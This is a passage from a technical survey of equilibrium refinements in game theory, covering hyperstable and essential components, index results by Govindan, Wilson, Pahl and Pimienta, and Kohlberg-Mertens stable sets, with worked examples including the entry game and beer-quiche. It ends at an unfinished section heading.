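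- **Player 2 must use R.** Without R, both M and B pay player 1 less than 0, so player 1 uses only T and Out. Player 2 then prefers z to C. But T pays more than 0 against every mixture of L and z, so player 1 would not use Out.
- **Player 1 cannot use T.** To use both T and Out, player 1 must be indifferent between them, and M and B are then worse than both. Against a mixture of T and Out alone, player 2 prefers L to R.
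- **Player 2 must use C.** Player 1 must use M or B, since against Out alone player 2 prefers z. Player 2 then prefers R to L, so L is out. If player 2 mixed only R and z, player 1 could be indifferent between M and Out, but B would be worse. Against M and Out, player 2 prefers C to R.
- **Player 1 must use both M and B.** Otherwise C and R could not be equally good for player 2. Both rows tie with Out only if player 2's overall mixture is P₄, which has 62 parts of L to 20 of C. Mixtures of C, R and z have at most 61 parts of L to 20 of C, so none of them equals P₄.

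The only equilibrium left is (T, L), however small ε is, so the Out component is essential but not hyperstable. Hauk and Hurkens point out that some earlier work, including a 1995 paper by Ritzberger and Jörgen Weibull, wrongly claimed that every essential set contains a hyperstable one. The example left open the weaker conjecture that components essential in *every* equivalent game have nonzero index.

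### When a completely mixed equilibrium has index 0

The Hauk-Hurkens component is two-dimensional and lies on the boundary of the set of mixed profiles. Pahl proved the original conjecture in 2026 for isolated, completely mixed equilibria at which the Jacobian of the payoff differences is at most one short of full rank. Such an equilibrium is essential exactly when its index is nonzero.

If the Jacobian has full rank, the index is +1 or −1 and the equilibrium is essential. The other case reduces to an equation in one variable:

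1. Write the equilibrium conditions as p₁ = 0, …, pₘ = 0, where each pⱼ is a payoff difference and m is the number of free probabilities. Since the rank is m − 1, we can number the equations so that the first m − 1 have linearly independent derivatives at the equilibrium.
2. By the inverse function theorem, p₁, …, pₘ₋₁ and one of the probabilities can serve as coordinates near the equilibrium. Setting the first m − 1 differences to zero leaves a curve. Let w measure position along it, with w = 0 at the equilibrium.
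3. On this curve the last difference pₘ is a function g(w) = awᵏ + higher powers of w, with a ≠ 0. It cannot be zero everywhere, because the equilibrium is isolated.
4. If k is odd, g changes sign at 0. The index is then +1 or −1, so the equilibrium is essential.
5. If k is even, g has the same sign on both sides of 0 and the index is 0. Suppose that g is positive there. A small bonus for one pure strategy changes the last equilibrium condition to g(w) = −δ, which has no solution near 0. All profiles near the equilibrium are completely mixed, so any equilibrium there would have to satisfy this condition. The original equilibrium is therefore not essential.

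In the three-player game of E. Solan and O. N. Solan, the last equation is 3x₁²/(1 − x₁²) = 0, so k = 2. Raising player 1's payoff from a by any small amount removes the equilibrium, even if the other two players' payoffs are unchanged.

The theorem also applies to an equilibrium on the boundary if every unused strategy is strictly worse than those in use, because we can delete the unused strategies and apply it to the game that remains. Suppose player 1 can take a payoff of −1 instead of entering the Solan game. Entering and then mixing evenly gives player 1 an expected payoff of 0, so the outside option is strictly worse. The equilibrium still has index 0 and is still not essential. The theorem does not cover components like the one in the Hauk-Hurkens game, because deleting strategies does not reduce them to a single completely mixed equilibrium.

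Pahl leaves open whether a completely mixed equilibrium can have index 0 and still be essential, but believes such an example exists. If the equilibrium in such an example is isolated, the Jacobian's rank there must be at least two below full. This rules out two-player games, where the Jacobian at an isolated completely mixed equilibrium is never singular, and three-player games with two strategies each, where its rank is at most one below full. An isolated example would need either at least four players, or three players, at least one with three or more strategies.

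Datta's method of turning polynomial equations into games seems a promising way to build a game with an essential equilibrium of index 0. One could start with a polynomial map whose zero has index 0 but persists under every small change in the coefficients. However, the resulting game may have more payoffs to vary than the map has coefficients, and some of these extra payoff changes may remove the equilibrium even though no small change in the coefficients removes the zero.

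## Adding duplicate strategies: when robustness and nonzero index coincide

Hauk and Hurkens's example left open the conjecture that a component is hyperstable, meaning essential in every equivalent game, exactly when its index is nonzero. A nonzero index is known to be sufficient. The difficult direction is to show that if a component has index 0, some equivalent game has arbitrarily small payoff perturbations that leave no equilibrium near the component. Govindan and Wilson proved a version of this in 2005 in which the equivalent game may change as the perturbation shrinks. Pahl and Pimienta later showed that a single equivalent game is enough if the original game comes from a tree with generic payoffs. The question is open for other games.

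### Uniform hyperstability

Let C be a component of equilibria of a game u. We translate a profile of an equivalent game ū back into u by replacing every duplicate with the mixture it copies. We then measure the profile's distance from C in u, however many duplicates ū has.

- C is hyperstable if for every ε > 0 and every game ū equivalent to u, there is a δ > 0 such that every game within δ of ū has an equilibrium that translates to a profile within ε of C.
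- C is uniformly hyperstable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every game ū equivalent to u, every game within δ of ū has an equilibrium that translates to a profile within ε of C.

The only change is that δ now comes before ū, so the same δ has to work for all equivalent games.

Let U be a closed neighbourhood of C that contains no other equilibria. For each equivalent game ū, let ρ(ū) be the largest number such that every payoff perturbation of ū smaller than ρ(ū) leaves an equilibrium in U. If arbitrarily small perturbations leave none, ρ(ū) is 0. Adding duplicates can lower ρ but never raise it. Hyperstability requires ρ(ū) to be positive for every ū, while uniform hyperstability requires a single positive lower bound for all of them. C could therefore be hyperstable but not uniformly hyperstable if ρ(ū) were always positive but approached 0 as the number of duplicates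 grew.

The bound γ/2 shows that a component of nonzero index is uniformly hyperstable. Govindan and Wilson (2005), in *Essential Equilibria*, proved the converse by showing that if the index is 0, we can choose ū to make ρ(ū) as small as we like. They use "essential" to mean "of nonzero index", and they state the theorem as an equivalence between connected uniformly hyperstable sets and essential components.

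*Characterization of Hyperstability*, the 2004 draft by Govindan and Wilson, also proves the uniform version of this result, because in its definition of hyperstability δ is chosen before the equivalent game. Its abstract uses only the word "hyperstable", without "uniformly", as does the abstract of Wilson's lecture on the same work, *Characterizations of Stable Equilibria of Games*. Under Pahl and Pimienta's definition of "hyperstable", the result stated in these abstracts would settle the whole conjecture.

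### How payoffs can imitate a map without fixed points

Suppose C has index 0. Hopf's theorem then gives a map that sends every profile to nearly best replies and has no fixed point near C. Govindan and Wilson turn this map into a rule g that assigns to each profile σ small bonuses for the players' pure strategies. These bonuses make replies close to the map's value at σ better than all others. A profile σ near C is not close to that value, so it is not an equilibrium of the game with bonuses g(σ).

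These bonuses depend on the profile, but a payoff table can produce only some kinds of dependence. If player 1's strategy L in the entry game earns a bonus of η₀ against ℓ and η₁ against r, its expected bonus is (1 − q)η₀ + qη₁, where q is again the probability of r. This is linear in q, so the table cannot produce an expected bonus that is 0 at q = 0, rises to η at q = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at q = 1.

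It can do so if we add a column m that duplicates the even mixture of ℓ and r, and give the bonus η only at (L, m). When player 2 plays ℓ and m with probability 1/2 each, q is 1/4 and the expected bonus is the desired η/2. But player 2 can also obtain q = 1/4 by playing ℓ with probability 3/4 and r with probability 1/4, and then the bonus is 0.

A small penalty on player 2's payoffs removes this ambiguity. The penalty is 0 for ℓ, α/4 for m and α for r, which is α times the square of the value of q that each column represents. Playing q = 1/4 with ℓ and m gives an expected penalty of α/8, while playing it with ℓ and r gives α/4. Player 2's payoffs are otherwise the same, so in equilibrium player 2 uses the combination with the lower penalty. Because the square is convex, combining neighbouring columns always gives the lowest expected penalty.

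The general proof works in the same way:

1. Divide each player's set of mixed strategies into small cells, and replace g by a close approximation that is linear in each player's strategy on every cell.
2. Add every corner of every cell as a duplicate strategy. When the players use corners, pay them the bonuses that g prescribes there.
3. Charge each player a small multiple α of a convex cost that is linear on each cell and bends between cells. In equilibrium, players then use only the corners of a single cell, so their expected bonuses are exactly g(σ), where σ is the profile they are playing in the original game.
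4. Let α go to 0. If equilibria remained near C for arbitrarily small α, they would have a limit σ near C that was an equilibrium with bonuses g(σ). There is no such profile, so for small enough α the perturbed game has no equilibrium near C.

One remaining difficulty is that a payoff table can make player 1's bonuses depend on the other players' strategies but not on player 1's own probabilities, while the map without fixed points may depend on both. For two players, Govindan and Wilson solve this by letting each player also name one of the opponent's pure strategies as a guess. The guesses do not affect payoffs, so the new strategies are duplicates. Where player 1's reply under the old map depends on player 1's own strategy, the new map uses player 2's guess about that strategy. The new map also replaces each guess with what the opponent actually plays, so all guesses would be correct at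 a fixed point, which would then give a fixed point of the old map. The old map has none near C. With more players, each player names a strategy of the next player in a fixed order.

The proof needs finer cells for smaller perturbations. For a perturbation of size δ, Govindan and Wilson use cells no wider than δ/(16M), where M bounds how fast payoffs change as strategies change. Halving δ can require about four times as many duplicates for a player who starts with three pure strategies. The proof constructs a separate equivalent game for each perturbation size, which rules out a uniform δ but does not produce a single game with ρ(ū) = 0. In the Hauk-Hurkens game, by contrast, one extra column was enough for every perturbation size.

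### Which equilibria can a perturbation leave?

With duplicate strategies, we can also choose where the nearby equilibria will be. The theorem of Govindan and colleagues lets us pick any finite number of completely mixed profiles near a component and assign each an index of +1 or −1, as long as the indices add up to the component's index. We can do this for every component at once, and the perturbed game then has no other equilibria.

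Near a component of index c, the number of equilibria can therefore be |c|, |c| + 2, |c| + 4 and so on. If c = 0, this number can be zero, the case Govindan and Wilson had already proved.

The column m shows part of this in the entry game. Add ε > 0 to player 2's payoff at (Out, m):

| | ℓ | m | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 + ε | 2, 2 |
| **L** | 3, 1 | 3/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| **R** | 0, 0 | 1/2, 3/2 | 1, 3 |

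Now (Out, m) is a strict equilibrium, so there is an equilibrium of index +1 at q = 1/2. Without m, adding ε at (Out, r) put this equilibrium at q = 1. An equilibrium of index −1 still appears near q = 1/3. There, player 1 plays L with probability 2ε/(1 + 2ε) and Out otherwise, while player 2 plays m with probability 2/3 and ℓ with probability 1/3. With a different mixture as the extra column, we can put the strict equilibrium at any point of the segment with q > 1/3. The theorem guarantees that we can also move the equilibrium of index −1, but this takes more duplicates.

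The theorem also explains why the 2005 result covers connected sets and not only components. A closed, connected set S of equilibria lies inside one component C. If S omits a point of C, we can choose all the profiles for C very close to that point. As the perturbations shrink, suitable equivalent games then have no equilibria near S, so S is not uniformly hyperstable. A connected uniformly hyperstable set must therefore be a whole component.

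Components of positive index have a similar characterization. They are exactly the minimal sets for which every generic payoff perturbation leaves an equilibrium of index +1 near the set, again with one δ for all equivalent games.

O'Neill's theorem for continuous maps is more flexible because it allows the new fixed points to lie in the component itself and to have any integer indices that sum to the component's index. In games, the chosen profiles must be completely mixed, so they can lie in the component only if it contains completely mixed profiles. The Out segment does not, because player 1 never plays L or R there. Pahl asks whether the restriction to indices +1 and −1 comes from the proof or from games themselves. Since every integer is the index of an isolated, completely mixed equilibrium of some three-player game, Pahl suggests that the theorem for games could in principle cover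 more indices.

### Trees with generic payoffs

Pahl and Pimienta proved the conjecture with plain hyperstability for two-player game trees with generic payoffs. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, report that a second paper by Pahl and Pimienta extends the result to any number of players. So for every component of index 0 in these games, there is an equivalent game in which arbitrarily small payoff perturbations can remove it.

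Their construction uses what they call the excluded game, the play that an equilibrium outcome leaves out. For the outcome Out in the entry game, this is the subgame after In. With a small probability ε, Nature (chance) makes the players play an altered version of the excluded game, so their choices there matter even if player 1 intends to stay out.

In the entry game, we first split Out into two strategies. Both choose Out, but Out-L includes a plan to play L after In, and Out-R a plan to play R. They have the same payoffs, so the game with four rows is equivalent to the original one. Now perturb it as follows. With probability 1 − ε, the players play the entry game as usual. With probability ε, Nature cancels player 1's choice between Out and In and sends the players straight to the subgame, where player 1 follows the plan and receives a bonus of 2 for L. Neither player knows in advance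 whether Nature will intervene. Player 1's expected payoffs are then

| Strategy | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|
| Out-L | 2(1 − ε) + ε(5 − 3q) |
| Out-R | 2(1 − ε) + εq |
| L | 3(1 − q) + 2ε |
| R | q |

No payoff of either player has changed by more than 3ε. To find the equilibria, start with player 1's plan:

- Out-L is better than Out-R, because 5 − 3q is at least 2 and q is at most 1. Out-R is better than R, because 2 is greater than q. Player 1 therefore always plans to play L.
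- Player 2 reaches the subgame with probability at least ε, and ℓ pays 1 against L while r pays 0. Player 2 therefore plays ℓ, so q = 0.
- Against ℓ, player 1 gets 3 + 2ε from L and 2 + 3ε from Out-L, and so enters.

The only equilibrium is (L, ℓ), however small ε is. No equilibrium remains near the Out component.

The bonus for L has to be large compared with the subgame's own payoffs. Without it, two equilibria would remain near the Out component. In one, player 1 plays Out-R and player 2 plays r. In the other, player 1 plays Out-L with probability 3/4 and Out-R with probability 1/4, while q is 3/4. The first corresponds to the subgame's equilibrium (R, r), which has index +1, and the second to its mixed equilibrium, which has index −1. A small bonus would only shift the mixed equilibrium. But because Nature intervenes only with probability ε, a large change in the excluded game is still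 a small change in the whole game. The table with four rows therefore works for every ε, and we do not need more duplicates as the perturbation shrinks.

### Why one equivalent game is enough

The reason that the size of the perturbation does not matter is easiest to see when player 1 has an outside option. Subtract a constant so that player 2 gets 0 after Out, and then add a bonus εb(t) for each column t that player 2 might choose. Let B(s, t) be player 2's payoff when player 1 enters with row s. Near the Out component player 1 enters rarely, so write the probability of row s as εvₛ times the probability of Out. Player 2's expected payoff from column t, divided by ε and by the probability of Out, is

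b(t) + the sum of vₛB(s, t) over all rows s.

Neither this expression nor player 1's conditions contain ε. Player 1's conditions require that no row give a higher payoff than Out and that every row with vₛ > 0 give the same payoff as Out. Whether all these conditions have a solution therefore does not depend on ε. If they have no solution for some equivalent game and some list of bonuses b, no equilibrium remains near the component, whatever the size of the perturbation. Govindan and Wilson credit von Schemde with a result earlier than their own theorem, which characterizes hyperstable components by their index in two-player games with an outside option.

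With more than two players, the effects can shrink at different rates. Suppose player 3 moves only if players 1 and 2 both deviate. If each deviates with probability proportional to ε, player 3 moves with probability proportional to ε². Dividing by a single power of ε is then not enough, which makes the problem harder.

Generic payoffs prevent accidental ties between an outcome and the play it leaves out. Suppose Out gave player 1 a payoff of exactly 1 in the entry game, the same as (R, r). When player 2 plays r, player 1 could then mix Out and R in any proportion. These equilibria would join the Out segment at q = 1, so a single component would contain more than one outcome, with no clear division between equilibrium play and excluded play. Any slight change in player 1's payoff from Out breaks this tie. Where equilibrium play itself involves mixing, generic payoffs also ensure that the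 indifference conditions still have a solution after a small change, with probabilities close to the original ones.

The theorem adds little for games in which all players move once and simultaneously, because every equilibrium of such a game is regular when payoffs are generic. It is informative for game trees with parts that equilibrium play does not reach.

Game trees with perfect information, where players always know all earlier moves, are a good example. With generic payoffs, backward induction gives a unique outcome by finding the best choice at each last decision point, then at the ones before it, and so on. Govindan and Wilson note that only the component with this outcome is hyperstable. All other components must therefore have index 0, and since the indices add up to +1, the backward-induction component has index +1.

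Suppose that a firm can stay out of a market, which pays it 0 and the incumbent 2. If it enters, the incumbent can share the market, which pays both firms 1, or start a price war, which costs both 1. Entry followed by sharing is a strict equilibrium with index +1. The firm also stays out in equilibrium if the incumbent threatens a price war with probability at least 1/2, and these equilibria form a component with index 0. This component disappears if the incumbent's payoff is any higher than 2 when the firm stays out and the incumbent planned to share, because planning to share is then strictly better for the incumbent whatever the firm does.

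### Games without generic payoffs

Govindan and Wilson conjecture that the equivalence between hyperstability and nonzero index does not extend to all finite games. If they are right, some component of index 0 has ρ(ū) > 0 in every equivalent game, although ρ(ū) gets arbitrarily close to 0 across these games. The component then survives all small enough payoff perturbations no matter how many duplicates we add, but how small they must be depends on the duplicates.

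The theorem for generic trees does not rule this out, even though every nongeneric game has generic games arbitrarily close to it. A small change in payoffs may split a component of index 0 into two equilibria, one of index +1 and one of index −1. Each of these survives all sufficiently small further changes, in every equivalent game. So moving to a nearby generic game need not bring us closer to a perturbation that leaves no equilibria.

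We also cannot always rescale the problem as we did with the outside option. In the three-player game of E. Solan and O. N. Solan, a payoff change of 4θ moved the equilibria by √θ, which is not proportional to the change. The game shows that a proof for all games would have to handle different rates at once, but it is not a counterexample because its mixed equilibrium is not essential.

A counterexample cannot have the same reduced normal form as a game tree to which Pahl and Pimienta's theorems apply, because equivalent games have the same hyperstable components and indices. Pahl's result on isolated, completely mixed equilibria also rules out those where the Jacobian's rank is at most one below full, because such an equilibrium with index 0 is not essential even in the original game.

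A counterexample would not necessarily be a reason to trust components of index 0. Suppose a modeller knows the payoffs only to within some fixed δ and believes that duplicate strategies should not affect the solution. By the 2005 theorem, any component of index 0 disappears under some perturbation of size δ in some equivalent game. For this modeller, it makes no difference whether the component also disappears under smaller perturbations of the same equivalent game.

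## Fully stable and stable sets: robustness to small mistakes

Hyperstable sets can contain equilibria in weakly dominated strategies. To exclude these, Kohlberg and Mertens kept the payoffs fixed and perturbed only the strategies. Their first version, fully stable sets, could still contain such equilibria, so they restricted the perturbations further to define stable sets.

### Fully stable sets

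Suppose player i can use only the mixed strategies in a polyhedron Pᵢ whose corners are completely mixed strategies. If Pᵢ nearly fills the set of all mixed strategies, player i can come close to any pure strategy but can never play it with certainty. A closed set K of equilibria has Property F if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, whenever every mixed strategy of each player is within δ of that player's polyhedron, the restricted game has an equilibrium within ε of K. A fully stable set is a closed set of equilibria that has Property F and contains no smaller closed set that has it.

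A corner near a pure strategy describes what happens when a player intends that strategy. Different corners can involve different mistakes, so a player may choose a strategy only because it is easier to carry out. Dominated strategies can therefore remain in fully stable sets.

In Kohlberg and Mertens's circle game, t and b both pay player 1 1 against L, while m pays −1. Against R, t pays 1 more than b. The game looks the same to player 2, with L, R and M in place of t, b and m, and (t, L) is the only admissible equilibrium. Now suppose that the players make the following mistakes, for some small δ:

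- A player 1 who intends t plays m with probability 3δ and b with probability δ. After any other intention, each of the two unintended rows has probability δ.
- A player 2 who intends R plays M with probability 3δ and L with probability δ. After any other intention, each of the two unintended columns has probability δ.

If player 1 plays close to t, player 2 strictly prefers to intend L, because L is at least as good as R and leads to M less often. Player 2 then plays R with probability δ, which gives t an advantage of about δ over b. But intending t instead of b raises the probability of m by 2δ, and each of these slips lowers player 1's payoff by about 2. Player 1 therefore gains about 3δ by intending b, and no equilibrium remains near (t, L). Every set with Property F must include one of the game's inadmissible equilibria.

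### KM-stable sets

To prevent this, Kohlberg and Mertens allowed only strategy perturbations, which shift all of a player's strategies by the same proportion δᵢ towards the same completely mixed strategy τᵢ. A closed set K of equilibria has Property S if for every ε > 0 there is a δ₀ > 0 such that, for every strategy perturbation with all δᵢ between 0 and δ₀, the perturbed game has an equilibrium within ε of K. A KM-stable set is a minimal closed set with Property S. Govindan and Wilson state the condition in terms of minimum probabilities, requiring player i to play each pure strategy sᵢ with probability at least δᵢτᵢ(sᵢ).

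Let ρ₋ᵢ be what the other players actually play, including their mistakes. The payoff from intending sᵢ is

(1 − δᵢ)uᵢ(sᵢ, ρ₋ᵢ) + δᵢuᵢ(τᵢ, ρ₋ᵢ).

The second term is the same for every sᵢ, so players' own mistakes do not affect their choices, though the mistakes of others do. Since ρ₋ᵢ gives every profile of the other players positive probability, a weakly dominated strategy is strictly worse than the strategy that dominates it. Players therefore never intentionally choose a weakly dominated strategy in an equilibrium of a perturbed game. In the circle game this leaves only t and L, so (t, L) is KM-stable by itself.

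Unlike a perfect equilibrium, a KM-stable set has to survive every sequence of shrinking mistakes. In 1981 Akira Okada had applied the stricter requirement to single equilibria, calling those that pass it strictly perfect. Dilmé (2024), in *Sequentially Stable Outcomes*, points out that many games of interest have no such equilibrium, even when payoffs are generic. The following game, which Hillas and Kohlberg take from the 1986 paper, has none:

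| | Player 1: L | Player 1: R | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **M** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

T strictly dominates M and B, so player 1 always intends T. Player 2 is indifferent against T, so player 2's choice depends only on the mistakes, with L better if M is the likelier mistake and R better if B is. Every equilibrium of this game is perfect, since equally likely mistakes leave player 2 willing to mix in any proportion. No single equilibrium is robust to all small mistakes, but the pair {(T, L), (T, R)} is, and it is the game's only KM-stable set. Although both points belong to the same component, the set is not connected.

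### Existence and nesting

Restricting players to polyhedra of mixed strategies amounts to a small payoff perturbation of an equivalent game. The equivalent game adds each corner of each polyhedron as a duplicate strategy. The perturbation then gives each player's original pure strategies the payoffs of nearby points in that player's polyhedron, for all players at once. If the polyhedra come within δ of every mixed strategy, no payoff changes by more than a fixed multiple of δ. Every strategy in the perturbed game has the payoffs of some point in its player's polyhedron, and every corner is available, so the equilibria correspond to those of the restricted game.

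A polyhedron can have any number of corners, and each adds a duplicate strategy. The number of duplicates does not matter for a component of nonzero index, because the same bound on payoff changes works for all equivalent games. Such a component therefore has Property F. Every game has such a component, so the Zorn's lemma argument for hyperstable sets gives a fully stable set inside it. If we limit the number of corners in advance, we can start from any hyperstable set. As the polyhedra grow towards the full strategy sets, their corners converge along a subsequence, and adding the limits as duplicates gives one equivalent game that works for the whole subsequence.

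Property F implies Property S, because the strategies (1 − δᵢ)σᵢ + δᵢτᵢ form a polyhedron with one corner for each pure strategy. Every fully stable set therefore contains a KM-stable set. So does every closed essential set, including every hyperstable set, because small mistakes are equivalent to small payoff changes in the original table. At least one KM-stable set therefore lies within a single component.

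The converses fail. In the circle game, {(t, L)} has Property S but not Property F. In the three-player game of E. Solan and O. N. Solan, the even mixture has Property F but is not essential. It belongs to every polyhedron close enough to the full strategy set and remains an equilibrium there because each player is indifferent among all their strategies.

### Deleting dominated strategies and inferior replies

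Every equilibrium in a KM-stable set K is admissible. To prove this, let K* be the set of points in K that are limits of equilibria of perturbed games as the mistakes vanish. K* is closed and has Property S. If it lacked Property S, some sequence of perturbed games with vanishing mistakes would have equilibria approaching K but none near K*. A subsequence of these equilibria would converge to a point of K, which would belong to K* by definition, a contradiction. Since K is minimal, K* = K. Each point of K is therefore perfect, by the argument used for essential equilibria, and so admissible.

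Kohlberg and Mertens's Proposition 6 says that K also contains a KM-stable set of the game that remains after we delete

- a weakly dominated strategy, or
- a strategy that is strictly worse than a best reply at every equilibrium in K.

The two parts have nearly the same proof. Let sᵢ be the strategy to delete:

1. Choose small mistakes for the smaller game. In the original game, use the same mistakes, except that player i also plays sᵢ by mistake with a tiny extra probability η.
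2. By Property S, this perturbed game has an equilibrium near K. Player i does not intend sᵢ there. If sᵢ is weakly dominated, it is strictly worse against completely mixed strategies. If it is an inferior reply throughout K, it is also inferior at every profile close enough to K.
3. Let η go to 0 while keeping the other mistakes fixed. A limit of these equilibria gives sᵢ no probability at all, so it is an equilibrium of the smaller perturbed game, and it is still near K.
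4. No equilibrium in K uses sᵢ, so K is also a set of equilibria of the smaller game. It has Property S there, and hence contains a KM-stable set.

We can delete a dominated strategy even if it ties with the best reply at some equilibrium in K, but we can delete an inferior reply only if it is strictly worse than the best reply at every equilibrium in K. Hillas and Kohlberg explain the difference by supposing that players are not certain the others will follow the solution. A little doubt is enough to make a weakly dominated strategy a bad choice. An undominated strategy is sure to remain a bad choice under such doubt only if it is strictly worse throughout K.

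These deletions also show why a solution may need to contain more than one equilibrium. In the game with rows T, M and B, deleting B makes L weakly dominate R, which leaves (T, L) as the only admissible equilibrium. Deleting M instead leaves only (T, R). No single equilibrium is the solution after both deletions, but the set {(T, L), (T, R)} contains the solution after either one.

### The entry game

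In the entry game, no equilibrium remains near the Out component if player 1 mistakenly plays L more than three times as often as R. Suppose that a player 1 who intends Out plays L by mistake with probability 0.008 and R with probability 0.001. Player 2 then expects 0.008 from ℓ but only 0.003 from r, and so chooses ℓ. Dividing both probabilities by a thousand would not change this choice, so there is no equilibrium near the Out component however rare the mistakes are. The strict equilibrium (L, ℓ) survives all small mistakes by itself and is the only KM-stable set.

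Other mistakes do leave equilibria near the Out component. Let b and c be the probabilities that τ₁ gives to L and R:

- If b < 3c, two equilibria remain nearby. In one, player 1 intends Out and player 2 intends r. In the other, player 1 intends L with the small probability δ₁(3c − b)/(1 − δ₁), which makes player 2 indifferent, and player 2 actually plays r with probability 1/3.
- If b = 3c, player 2 is indifferent while player 1 intends Out, so r can have almost any probability above 1/3.
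One might object that nothing makes L the likelier mistake. But Property S does not assume any theory of mistakes, which is why it requires survival under all of them. Deleting R and then r, as in the proof that the Out component is not hyperstable, gives the same answer without mentioning probabilities.

It matters that a mistake fixes the whole plan. If player 1 makes separate mistakes at each move in the tree, a player 1 who enters by accident still chooses deliberately between L and R. The players can then expect (R, r) after In, whether player 1 entered deliberately or by accident, and Out survives. Dilmé's definition of sequentially stable outcomes uses mistakes of this kind. It requires that, for every sequence of vanishing mistakes at individual moves, there are nearly optimal strategies whose outcomes converge to the given one.

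Pahl and Pimienta note that Out is sequentially stable in the entry tree but not in a well-known equivalent tree. In the second tree, player 1 has a further option X after In, a lottery that gives the payoffs of Out with probability 3/4 and leads to L with probability 1/4. X gives player 1 a payoff of 2.25 against ℓ and 1.5 against r, so it strictly dominates R. With R ruled out, player 2 prefers ℓ, player 1 prefers L to X, and (L, ℓ) is the subgame's only equilibrium. Out fails KM-stability in both trees. Playing X by mistake is the same as making a certain mixture of the mistakes Out and L, so adding X to the table creates no new kind of strategy perturbation.

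### Finding stable sets by elimination

It is often easier to rule out components than to check every possible mistake directly. A signalling game of David Kreps's is the standard example, usually told as the beer-quiche story of Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*. Player 1 is weak with probability 0.1 and strong with probability 0.9, and knows which. Player 1 chooses a breakfast, and player 2 sees the choice and decides whether to fight. Strong types prefer beer and weak types prefer quiche. Choosing the other breakfast, a false signal, costs player 1 1, and a fight costs player 1 2:

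| Player 1's payoff | Beer, no fight | Beer, fight | Quiche, no fight | Quiche, fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Weak** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Player 2 gets 1 for fighting a weak type or leaving a strong type alone, and 0 otherwise.

There are two equilibrium outcomes. Both types choose beer in one and quiche in the other, and player 2 does not fight in either. Player 2 supports the quiche outcome by fighting with probability at least 1/2 after beer, which keeps the strong type from switching. We can rule out this outcome by Proposition 6:

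1. In every equilibrium with the quiche outcome, the weak type gets 3 from quiche and at most 1 from beer. Any plan in which the weak type chooses beer is therefore strictly inferior, and we delete it.
2. Only the strong type can now choose beer, so not fighting after beer weakly dominates fighting. We delete the plans in which player 2 fights after beer.
3. The strong type gets 3 from beer and at most 2 from quiche, so no equilibrium with the quiche outcome remains.

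Some component must contain a KM-stable set, and the quiche component does not, so the beer component does. Pahl and Pimienta instead reject the quiche outcome by calculating that its component has index 0.

Under the quiche outcome, player 2 is willing to fight after beer only if at least half of those who choose beer by mistake are weak. Strong types are nine times as common, so the weak type must make this mistake at least nine times as often. Dilmé uses such mistakes to show that quiche is the outcome of a sequential equilibrium, which requires only one suitable sequence of mistakes. If both types are equally likely to make the mistake, player 2 does not fight after beer, and the strong type switches to beer.

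The beer outcome can adjust to any small mistakes. If too many strong types choose quiche by mistake, player 2 is unwilling to fight after quiche, so the weak type starts to choose it deliberately. Once half of those choosing quiche are weak, player 2 is indifferent and can fight about half the time, which leaves the weak type indifferent between quiche and beer. The same adjustment fails for the quiche outcome, because there the strong type is tempted to switch to beer, which makes player 2 even less willing to fight after beer.

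Cho and Kreps turned such reasoning into restrictions on what player 2 may believe after an unexpected signal. Their intuitive criterion rejects an equilibrium if some type would gain by deviating once player 2 rules out types that could not gain from the deviation. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) notes that this criterion and the related divinity criterion are weaker than never a weak best response (the deletion of inferior replies in Proposition 6). KM-stability is stronger still. Pahl and Pimienta discuss a game from Cho and Kreps's paper with three types, in which the outcome where all types send the same signal passes all these tests but is not KM-stable. *Outcome Destabilization* (Dilmé, 2025) reinterprets the standard criteria as ways of finding a sequence of mistakes that an outcome cannot survive, much like the mistakes that eliminated Out in the entry game.

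The method also works for repeated games. Suppose that two players play the following game twice, seeing the first result before they play again:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

Van Damme showed in 1989 that playing (T, L) twice is not a KM-stable outcome. We can see why using Proposition 6. Player 2 gets 2 in total from this outcome. Player 2's plans to play R and then L earn 0 in the first round and at most 1 in the second, so we can delete them. If player 1 now sees R in the first round, player 2 must be planning R again, and player 1's best reply is B. Player 2 can therefore earn 4 by deviating, so the outcome is not stable. The same argument does not apply to alternating between (T, L) and (B, R), which gives each player 5, because a player who deviates in the first round earns nothing in that round and at most 4 in the second. Van Damme found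 that the alternating outcome is stable.

Elimination becomes harder when there are many candidates. According to Dilmé, economists rarely apply KM-stability because ruling out every alternative is usually infeasible and proving stability directly is often impractical. Govindan and Wilson call checking Mertens's later definition "a forbidding task". They suggest starting with iterated dominance and forward induction, looking only at connected sets of admissible equilibria, and then testing the remaining sets against perturbations chosen for the application.

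Like hyperstability, KM-stability can conflict with the form of forward induction that van Damme proposed. Hillas and Kohlberg discuss an example of van Damme's in which player 1 can stay out or enter and play U or D:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **U** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

After entry, (U, L) is the only equilibrium that gives player 1 more than 2, so van Damme's argument excludes Out. But Proposition 6 does not, because U and D are each best replies at some equilibrium in the Out component.

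The Out component contains a KM-stable set with two equilibria, in which player 2 plays (L, C, R) with probabilities (1/3, 2/3, 0) or (2/3, 1/3, 0). When U is twice as likely as D, player 2 is indifferent between L and C and prefers both to R. If mistakes make U more than twice as likely as D, player 1 can restore the ratio by intentionally playing D with a small probability, since Out and D both pay 2 against the first mixture. If mistakes make U less than twice as likely as D, player 1 can restore the ratio by intentionally playing U with a small probability, since Out and U both pay 2 against the second mixture.

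Hillas and Kohlberg find nothing wrong with Out here. At the first equilibrium, player 1 is indifferent between Out and D and prefers both to U, so player 2 has no reason to conclude from an unexpected entry that player 1 chose U. The index gives a different result from KM-stability. Because (U, L) is strict and has index +1, the Out component has index 0, and some equivalent games have arbitrarily small payoff perturbations that leave no equilibrium near it.

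## Whether a stable set must contain a proper equilibrium

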